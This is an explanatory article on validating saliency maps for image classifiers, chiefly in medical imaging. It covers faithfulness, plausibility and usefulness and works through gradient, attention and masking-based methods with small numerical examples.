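# Testing whether saliency maps of image classifiers are faithful, plausible and useful to clinicians

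## What saliency maps are and what validating them means

An image classifier is a function that takes in an image and returns a number for each class in a fixed list. This number is the class score, usually a probability or the raw value behind it. For example, a classifier with the classes "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" takes in a grey-scale chest X-ray as a grid of perhaps a million brightness values and returns two scores. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled images by adjusting millions of internal weights until the scores agree with the labels. A trained classifier can be very accurate, but its scores come without reasons. A radiologist who sees a pneumonia score of 0.94 cannot tell whether it came from a shadow in the left lung or from something else in the picture.

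A saliency map is meant to explain a classifier's score. It gives each pixel or region a number for how much it mattered to the score, and software usually displays these numbers as a coloured overlay on the image. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed for a model that is already trained and does not change the model. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) defined the task as ranking the pixels of a given image I by their influence on S(I), the score that the classifier gives to one chosen class on that image. A map therefore applies to only one class and one image, so each patient's X-ray needs its own.

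Even for a very simple classifier, there is more than one reasonable way to define a pixel's "influence". Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(I) = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + b. Simonyan and colleagues take the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. By this measure, a black pixel (value 0) with a weight of 2 matters, because a small rise in its brightness raises the score by twice as much. But the pixel contributes 2 × 0 = 0 to the current score, so it doesn't matter if importance means contribution to that score. Deep networks are far from weighted sums, which leaves much more room for methods to give different results.

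### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Validating a map means checking that it has some property its user needs. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how well the map reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what a human, often an expert, considers the relevant evidence. Usefulness is whether the map helps its user do a task better, such as diagnosing a patient.

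An invented example shows that faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties. A hospital with a large respiratory ward supplies many of the X-rays in a training set. Its technicians put a small marker in the corner of every image, and most of its patients have pneumonia. The network learns to predict pneumonia from the marker and ignores the lungs. Such a feature is called a shortcut, and real medical classifiers have relied on shortcuts. One patient's X-ray gets a pneumonia score of 0.94, which falls to 0.08 when the marker is covered but doesn't change when both lungs are covered. Two saliency methods are then applied to this X-ray. The first produces a map that highlights the corner, which is faithful, but any radiologist would find it absurd. The second highlights a hazy patch in the left lung, exactly where a radiologist would look, so its map is plausible but unfaithful to a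 classifier that ignores the lungs.

| | Map marks the corner | Map marks the lung |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier relies on the marker** | faithful, implausible | unfaithful, plausible |
| **Classifier relies on the lung** | unfaithful, implausible | faithful, plausible |

Anyone looking at a saliency map can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the classifier. A strange map may come from a bad explanation method or from a bad classifier. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, points out that visual inspection cannot distinguish the two.

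The corner map is clearly more useful to a developer because it exposes the fault. The developer can then crop out the markers or collect images from more hospitals. The lung map hides the fault, so the classifier may be released with it.

The doctor's case is more complicated. If the patient really has pneumonia in the left lung, the lung map may help by luck, by leading the doctor to look there. But if the next patient from that hospital has a broken rib and healthy lungs, the score is again high, the map again marks a bit of lung, and the doctor has a wrong answer with what looks like evidence for it. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), call plausible maps for wrong outputs "misleading explanations". If this doctor had the corner map and knew how to read it, they would know to disregard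 the score, but the map would not help anyone find pneumonia.

Jin and colleagues also prove that plausibility alone cannot make a doctor and a classifier more accurate together than the better of the two is alone. Suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time and the classifier 90%, and persuasive maps lead the doctor to accept 60% of the classifier's answers. If the maps are equally persuasive when the classifier is wrong, acceptance doesn't depend on correctness, and the pair's accuracy is a weighted average, 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%, which is lower than the classifier's. The pair can beat both only if the maps are less convincing when the classifier is wrong.

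Experiments on real models also show that a gain in plausibility need not bring a gain in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier with and without a reward for giving matching maps when an image was flipped or cropped. The reward raised the share of images in which the map's highest-valued pixel fell inside the tumour from 27% to 36%. But of three faithfulness tests, which remove or restore parts of the image and track the classifier's score, one improved slightly, one got slightly worse and one did not change. The experiment covered a single dataset and a single type of map.

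A saliency map can be both plausible and faithful. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), an audit of medical models, compares maps with radiologists' annotations and also covers the image patch by patch to see whether the patches marked by the map affect the output. Every vision-language model in the audit, which takes in images and text together, failed at least one test, while the classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all of them.

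Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. Each graph came with a heatmap that was said to show which part the AI had used. The researchers had written the AI's rule themselves, so they could set the heatmap's overlap with the decisive part of the graph at 100, 85, 70 or 55%. People predicted worse at 70 and 55% than at 100%, while the comparison between 85 and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants scored well above chance. The task was deliberately artificial so that participants could not rely on knowledge or visual intuition as a radiologist would. Still, the study suggests that small gains on a faithfulness measure may make no difference to the person looking at the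 map.

### Where the distinction comes from

The usual reference for separating faithfulness from plausibility is a paper on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg took both terms from earlier writers and argued that researchers kept confusing them, often without saying which one they were testing. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible kind in this case, because the judge would be convinced by reasoning the model didn't use.

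Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation are not evidence of its faithfulness, because someone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also reject improved user performance as evidence. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, and their decisions would improve. The system would be useful even though none of its heatmaps showed how the model reasoned.

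They also advised asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all. Any explanation simplifies the model, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails.

### Four criteria from researchers at the FDA

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues proposed a version of this scheme for medical imaging, with four criteria: consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the version published in January 2026 carries a disclaimer that it is not FDA policy. They illustrated the first three criteria by applying two common map methods, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, to 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which had one lesion.

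A saliency method is consistent if it produces nearly identical maps for nearly identical images. To test this, the evaluator adds noise, rotates the image slightly or lowers the radiation dose, then compares the maps before and after. One measure is intersection over union, the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. In the mammogram trial, the maps fluctuated noticeably with dose and rotation although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Consistency is a weak requirement, since a map that highlighted the hospital's marker every time would meet it perfectly.

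To test plausibility, the evaluator compares the map with a human reference, such as a radiologist's outline of the lesion, using the same overlap measure or a rank correlation. A plausible map for pneumonia marks the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect to see signs of it. Lago and colleagues suggest that eye-tracking could add to the human reference the surrounding tissue that radiologists also examine.

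The paper uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness and lists several tests for it. One scrambles the network's weights, which should change a faithful map. Another applies the saliency method to a model whose workings are known. A third removes the features that the map ranks highest and checks that this changes the output more than removing other features does. Ablation-CAM did better than Eigen-CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. In one illustration, the researchers erased the hottest region of an image. The prediction did not change but the heatmap changed a lot, and they count this as a sign of higher fidelity. By their own removal test, however, an unchanged prediction should count against the map.

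A useful map is relevant to the clinical task and understandable to clinicians. Testing this requires a study with medical professionals, for instance one that measures their accuracy and time on the task with and without the map. The mammogram trial did not include such a study.

Lago and colleagues want the tests done in this order so that only methods that pass the first three go on to expensive studies with clinicians. They set no pass marks, leaving those to each application. The order is open to objection because it puts plausibility before fidelity. They note that a map highlighting patient information in the background of an image could be faithful to a flawed classifier but score badly on plausibility. In their sequence, that map would fail at the second stage, before its fidelity was tested. They put plausibility first because the framework is meant for clinicians rather than developers,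 but clinicians also have an interest in knowing when a classifier relies on the wrong information. Jin and colleagues recommend against making plausibility the goal when judging or tuning explanation methods, chiefly because doing so makes misleading explanations more likely. They would use it only as an intermediate step in working out how useful an explanation is to its users.

### Why there is no answer key

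Researchers can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but they have no comparable way to check a saliency map because there is no independent record of which parts of the image the network used. Anyone with the model can inspect every weight and intermediate value, but those millions of numbers don't readily show that the network relied on, for example, a corner of the image. The saliency map being tested is supposed to provide that explanation.

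For years researchers judged saliency maps by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a series of early methods whose developers competed to produce the cleanest-looking maps. One group stated that a quantitative test was impossible without a ground truth. Other researchers used human annotations in place of a ground truth. Jin and colleagues cite a count of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, of which 68 measured plausibility. However, an annotation records where the disease is, and the classifier may have relied on something else.

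The remaining option is indirect evidence, mainly from changing the image or the model and observing what happens. Each test relies on its own assumptions, so the test has to be checked too. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) called this the meta-evaluation problem in their paper *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*.

A good model may need to use a feature that carries no information about the answer, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. In an X-ray version of their simplest example, the brightness of a lung patch is the disease signal plus the exposure of the film, and the brightness of a patch of empty background is the exposure alone. The best classifier subtracts the background brightness from the lung brightness. A map that marks the background is therefore faithful to the classifier's calculation, but a developer who sees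 it will probably suspect a shortcut where there is none. So even a faithful map does not show whether the classifier is sound.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness also depends on what one takes the map to mean, which the map itself leaves open. Suppose the invented X-ray has a marker in each upper corner, either marker is enough for a score of 0.94, and a map highlights only the left one. Blanking out everything except the left marker leaves the score at 0.94, so the highlighted region is sufficient for the output. Blanking out only the left marker also leaves the score at 0.94, because the right one remains, so the output does not depend on the highlighted region. The map passes the first test and fails the second, even though neither test contains a mistake.

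Shanklin and colleagues prove that three published measures, two of them built on these ideas of sufficiency and dependence, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that searching further for one correct measure will not resolve this, and that the choice of measure has to depend on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to remove every shortcut needs to know about both markers, so a map that shows only the left one is not good enough. A doctor deciding whether to disregard this one score may need to know only about the left marker.

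## Saliency maps from gradients, activations and attention

A neural network computes class scores in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the scores. Many saliency methods build their maps from these internal numbers. They need access to the network itself, but most take only one or a few extra passes through it, so they are much faster than methods that mask the image piece by piece.

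### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The gradient of a class score S is a list with one number per pixel: the rate at which S changes as that pixel gets brighter. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, with the same routine that adjusts the weights during training. Simonyan and colleagues chose the gradient because a deep network behaves almost like a weighted sum for images very close to the given one, and the gradient supplies the weights of that sum. Their map gives pixel i the value

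Mᵢ = |∂S/∂Iᵢ|

For a colour image, a pixel's value in the saliency map is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. This value is the pixel's sensitivity, or how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in brightness there. Because the absolute value removes the sign, the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the speckle is meaningless. They followed one pixel's gradient along a short path between two images that look identical to a person. It swung sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy is to make n copies of the image, add fresh random noise to each copy and average the gradients:

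SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂Iᵢ, with each gradient taken at a different noisy copy

Each pixel's value in the map is the classifier's average sensitivity to that pixel over many copies of the image with slight noise added. Noise of 10 to 20% of the brightness range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Some speckle remains, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of it to noise that pushes pixels outside the valid brightness range.

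Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does. If so, smoothing it away would make a map more plausible but less faithful.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

Rᵢ = Iᵢ × ∂S/∂Iᵢ

If the classifier is a weighted sum, this number is exactly the amount that the pixel adds to the score. It can rank pixels in the opposite order to the gradient, even in a model with only two pixels. Take S = 10·I₁ + 1·I₂ and an image in which the first pixel is nearly black and the second is bright:

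| | Brightness | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel 1** | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| **Pixel 2** | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |

Pixel 1 has the larger gradient, but pixel 2 contributes 0.9 to the total score of 1.4. Both maps are correct, because the first shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel and the second shows how much each pixel contributes to it.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with an investment example. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, show where the next dollar would add most, while the contributions, $105,000 and $10,000,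 show how the predicted $115,000 is made up. A doctor who wants to know which part of an X-ray produced a score of 0.94 needs contributions, but a plain gradient map shows sensitivities.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives every pixel with the value 0 a score of 0, so the map cannot highlight it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the map for a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background will therefore never highlight the ball. Air also looks black on a chest X-ray, so if the software stores black as 0, the map cannot highlight the pocket of air around a collapsed lung, however much the classifier relies on it. Many programs shift pixel values so that 0 stands for average brightness, and then the map cannot highlight average grey areas. The multiplication can also copy edges from the image into the map, which makes the map look sharper than the gradient alone.

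### Integrated Gradients

Gradient maps and gradient-times-input maps can both miss an important pixel. Suppose the score depends on one pixel x and rises with it up to a ceiling, S = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, because making the pixel slightly brighter or darker would not change the score. Gradient times input is therefore also 0, even though lowering the pixel to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

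Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem. The user picks a reference image I′, often called the baseline, which is usually all black. The method fades from the reference to the real image in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

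Rᵢ = (Iᵢ − I′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(I′ + t(I − I′))/∂Iᵢ dt

In the one-pixel example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole score. For a real image, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations.

The number is the part of the score difference between the reference and the image that the method assigns to the pixel. These parts always add up to the full difference:

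Σ Rᵢ = S(I) − S(I′)

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the values in its map sum to the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and for a baseline. If an X-ray has a pneumonia score of 0.94 and a black baseline image has a score of 0.02, the values sum to 0.92, and a region whose values sum to 0.46 accounts for half of the difference. The values in a plain gradient map can't be read as shares of a score difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also states that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the values.

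Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, S = min(x₁, x₂), the reference is 0 for both, and the image has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the full score of 1 to x₁. Another method changes the features from their reference values to their image values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects on S, which gives each feature ½. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective. The result also depends on the reference image, and with a black reference, black pixels again get 0.

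### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the score among the pixels, but it works backwards through the layers. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score at the output and call it relevance. Each unit then splits its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

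Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer. If unit k has a relevance of 0.6 and two units supplied 3 and 1 to it, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. If they supplied 3 and −1, they receive 0.9 and −0.3. Both pairs add up to 0.6, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. Each pixel ends up with a share of the score, and positive shares count as evidence for the class and negative shares as evidence against it.

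The rule gives extreme values when large inputs nearly cancel. If two units supplied 3 and −2.99, their sum is 0.01, and they receive 180 and −179.4 when 0.6 is divided between them. A common variant, the ε-rule, prevents this by adding a small number ε to the size of the sum. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to images of tissue with ε = 1. With that setting, the two units receive about 1.78 and −1.78. These values are much smaller, but nearly all of the 0.6 is lost, so the map no longer adds up to the score.

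Another variant, the αβ-rule, computes shares separately for positive and negative inputs, then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. In the earlier example, the units that supplied 3 and −1 receive 0.6 and 0 when α = 1 and β = 0, and 1.2 and −0.6 when α = 2 and β = 1. Both settings preserve the total, but the first produces a map with no evidence against the class, while the second produces one with plenty. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and gave an example of a rule that preserves the total but makes no sense.

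Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule gives the same map as gradient times input if ε is negligible and the network uses only rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Many image classifiers use ReLUs throughout, and for these classifiers, agreement between the two maps is no evidence that either is right.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a heatmap should also report the choices behind it, such as the reference image or rule. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

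### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is widespread in medical imaging. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Filters in early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and filters in late layers respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore took the feature maps F¹, F², … of the last convolutional layer, which combine this detail about content with a rough record of position. The method has four steps:

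1. Average the gradients in each channel. For channel k, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of Fᵏ and take the mean over the Z cells: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Fᵏᵢⱼ. A positive αₖ means that a stronger response from filter k raises the score, on average over the image.
2. Multiply each feature map by its αₖ and add the results together: Σₖ αₖFᵏ.
3. Keep the positive part by setting every negative cell to 0: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖFᵏ). Selvaraju and colleagues reason that the negative cells probably belong to other classes.
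4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, filling in the values between cells by interpolation. The software then rescales the map so that its highest value is 1 and lays it over the image in colour.

The value at each location measures how strongly that area activated the filters that, on average, raise the class score. The third step removes all evidence against the class, so a doctor cannot see from the map whether any part of the lung counted against pneumonia. Rescaling makes the hottest spot look equally hot whether the pneumonia score is 0.94 or 0.10.

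The saliency maps are coarse because the last feature maps are small. In VGG, a common network, they have 14 × 14 cells. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is 2.5 cm wide, so a 1 cm nodule can fit inside a single cell. Interpolation turns the cells into smooth blobs but adds no detail. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers were much worse at telling classes apart.

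### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can move the highlight to the wrong place. For example, a network's last layer might have one feature map with two cells, one over the lung and one over the heart, and its score might be S = 4 × lung − 2 × heart. If the activations are 2 for the lung and 3 for the heart, the score is 8 − 6 = 2. The gradients are 4 and −2, and their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average, which leaves them unchanged, so the map highlights the heart most even though the heart lowered the score.

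HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

Σₖ (∂S/∂Fᵏ) ⊙ Fᵏ, where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell

In the example, this gives 8 for the lung and −6 for the heart, their exact contributions to the score. Setting the negative value to 0 leaves only the lung highlighted. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to feature maps instead of pixels.

Draelos and Carin found the same kind of error in a real classifier of chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps for ordinary photographs. For most classes, the workers judged that the Grad-CAM map focused more on the named object, so the less faithful method often looked more plausible.

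HiResCAM's advantage over Grad-CAM depends on the network. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the score if the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. Neither method has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers. Many popular networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, average each feature map to one number before the final layer. All cells of a feature map then have the same gradient, so the two methods give identical maps. The proof also applies to cells of the last feature maps, not to pixels. Each cell depends on a wider area of the image than the patch it covers, so even an exact HiResCAM map shows only roughly where the evidence is.

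### Attention maps in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. It adds one extra token, the classification token, and computes the class scores from it at the end. In every layer, each token collects information from all the tokens in proportion to a set of attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights.

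Last-layer attention is the simplest map to read from such a network. It takes the weights that connect the classification token to each patch j in the final layer and averages them over the H heads:

aⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(class, j)

A last-layer attention map scores each patch by the share of the classification token's attention it receives in that layer. But by the final layer, a patch's token also contains information from other patches. Suppose a network has two layers and two patches. In the first layer, patch 1 gives 90% of its attention to patch 2, while patch 2 and the classification token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 80% of its attention to patch 1 and 20% to patch 2. The map highlights patch 1, although much of the information in its token came from patch 2.

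Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed on language models, follows the information back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer to get one table of weights, A. A transformer also adds each token's old content to the new, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix Id, which stands for a token keeping its own content. It then multiplies the tables of all L layers together:

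Â = ½A + ½Id, and rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The number estimates how much of a patch's original information reached the classification token through all the layers. In the example, rollout gives 0.22 to patch 1 and 0.28 to patch 2, which reverses their order. In Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer text model, rollout matched the effect of blanking out each word more closely than last-layer attention did. Rollout is still an approximation, because it uses only the attention weights and leaves out everything else the layers do to the tokens. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout values as a description of the attention weights, not of the network's exact internal states.

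Neither attention map is specific to a class. The network computes one set of attention weights for the image, and the final layer then turns the classification token into a separate score for each class. A breast MRI classifier with the classes "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant" therefore has the same rollout map for all three. A bright patch on the map may have raised, lowered or not changed the malignant score. A doctor who sees the map beside the word "malignant" could easily take it for evidence of cancer.

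Gradients can tie the map to a class. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, credit Chefer and colleagues with showing that attention alone can mislead and with combining it with gradients. In a common form of gradient-weighted rollout, the software computes the gradient Gₕ of the chosen class score with respect to each head's attention weights, multiplies the two, keeps the positive part and averages over the heads:

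Ā = (1/H) Σₕ max(0, Gₕ ⊙ Aₕ), and map = (Id + Ā_L) × … × (Id + Ā₁)

Each patch's number estimates how much of its information reached the classification token through connections that would raise the chosen score if strengthened. Because the estimate depends on the chosen score, the malignant and benign maps can now differ. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also work on vision transformers if the software arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats them as feature maps.

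Gradient-based maps do better than attention maps in faithfulness tests, and this seems to be partly because they include class information. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) built versions of the gradient-based maps that averaged over the three classes of a breast MRI transformer, and the differences from plain attention maps became much smaller.

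## Saliency maps from masking parts of the image

The experiment on the invented X-ray was to cover the marker, run the classifier again and compare the class scores. Researchers call such a change to the image a perturbation. Perturbation methods run hundreds or thousands of these experiments on one image and combine the results into a saliency map.

Most of these methods need only the network's scores, not its weights or activations. This matters in healthcare, where many networks are proprietary and outsiders cannot examine the internal layers, as Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. The methods differ in which parts of the image they hide, what they replace the hidden pixels with (such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image), and how they turn scores into a map.

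### Sliding-window occlusion

The simplest method slides a grey square across the image and records the score at each position. The map shows how far the score falls:

importance of a position = S(I) − S(I with the square at that position)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a square to mask parts of a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the score for "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the classifier's top label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in a late layer responded to the lettering, but the score depended most on the wheel, so a map of that layer's activations would have highlighted the wrong part of the image.

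The size of the square limits how much detail the map can show. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide. On a chest X-ray 35 cm across, that square would be 10 cm wide, so the map could not separate a small nodule from the lung around it. A smaller square gives finer detail, but it may hide only part of a large abnormality and leave the score almost unchanged.

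Occlusion also misses evidence that appears twice. Suppose a patient has a hazy patch in each lung, and the classifier gives a pneumonia score of 0.9 if at least one patch is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either patch alone leaves the score at 0.9 because the other is still visible. The occlusion map therefore gives both patches an importance of 0, although they are the only evidence in the image. Their importance shows only when both are covered at once, which lowers the score to 0.1.

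### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides many regions at once and at random. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, break the image version into five steps, which in slightly different order are:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
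2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random selection of superpixels in each. By default, the software fills a hidden superpixel with its own mean colour, though some versions fill it with generated content.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the class score.
4. Give each copy a weight w = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image and σ is a setting. Copies with few hidden superpixels get the largest weights.
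5. Find the weighted sum g = b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … that best predicts the scores. Here zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The software chooses the β values that minimise Σ w × (score − g)².

The number βⱼ becomes the value of superpixel j in the map. It estimates how much the score rises when that superpixel is visible.

LIME can detect the two patches that occlusion misses. If all four combinations of visible and hidden patches count equally, the mean score is 0.9 with A visible and 0.5 with A hidden, so A gets a value of 0.4, as does B. If the weight halves with each hidden patch, both values fall to about 0.27. As σ shrinks and the weights concentrate on the original image, both values approach 0, which is the value occlusion gives. The choice of σ can therefore determine whether the map shows the patches.

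The fitted sum can also describe the classifier badly. With equal weights it is 0.3 + 0.4z_A + 0.4z_B, which predicts a score of 1.1 for the full image, although a probability cannot exceed 1. No weighted sum can reproduce an "either patch is enough" rule. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may be too irregular for a weighted sum to describe it faithfully, even close to the image. They suggest reporting how well the sum fits the scores of the masked copies.

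LIME's maps also depend on how the image is divided into superpixels. If one superpixel contains both a nodule and healthy lung, LIME must give both the same value. Chockler and colleagues note that LIME never refines the initial division, so a crude one adds irrelevant pixels to the explanation. Some features aren't confined to any part of the image, so masking parts can't isolate them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that no selection of superpixels can explain. The same would be true of a medical classifier that relied on the film's overall exposure.

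### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For an image, the players are regions and the payoff is the class score. Start with every region hidden, reveal the regions one at a time in some order, and note how much the score changes when region i appears. The Shapley value of region i is the average of this change over all possible orders:

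φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ S(T and i visible) − S(T visible) ]

The sum is over every set T of regions that does not include i, and n is the number of regions. The fraction is the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in T come before i.

In the two-patch example, whichever patch appears first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each patch gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. These values sum to 0.8, the difference between the scores with everything visible and everything hidden. Shapley values always sum to this difference, a property called completeness that Integrated Gradients also satisfies. A region that lowers the score gets a negative value.

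Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every combination of regions. For 50 superpixels there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, so practical methods estimate the values. Chockler and colleagues describe SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as a family of such estimates. KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum to the scores of randomly masked copies, as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. GradientSHAP averages gradients similarly to Integrated Gradients, so it needs access to the gradient.

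### RISE

RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, works without superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a 7 × 7 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to a little more than the size of the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and crop it at a random offset so that the edges fall in different places. The classifier then scores the image under each of N masks, and pixel i gets the value

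RISEᵢ = (1 / Np) × Σₖ S(image under mask k) × Mₖ(i)

where Mₖ(i) is 1 if mask k leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and p is the chance that a pixel is visible, here ½. The value is the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this reading ignores the partly dimmed pixels at the soft edges. Petsiuk and colleagues use large cells because masks that switch single pixels would need far more samples, and because networks can react erratically to scattered changes in individual pixels.

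In the two-patch example, A and B each get 0.9, since the score is always 0.9 when either is visible. A piece of background gets 0.7, the average score over all masks. A region with no influence on the score can therefore have a RISE value of 0.7, so only the differences between values within a map are informative.

In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the network gave a photograph of several sheep a score for "cow" as well as "sheep". The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

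### Sufficient regions and destroying regions

Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and RISE all give every region a number. A mask can instead answer a yes-or-no question about one region. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two such questions:

- The **smallest sufficient region** is the smallest part of the image that is enough by itself for a confident classification.
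- The **smallest destroying region** is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

In their example, a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region contained only parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers, yet the classifier still gave "seal" a probability above 90%. The smallest destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the seals.

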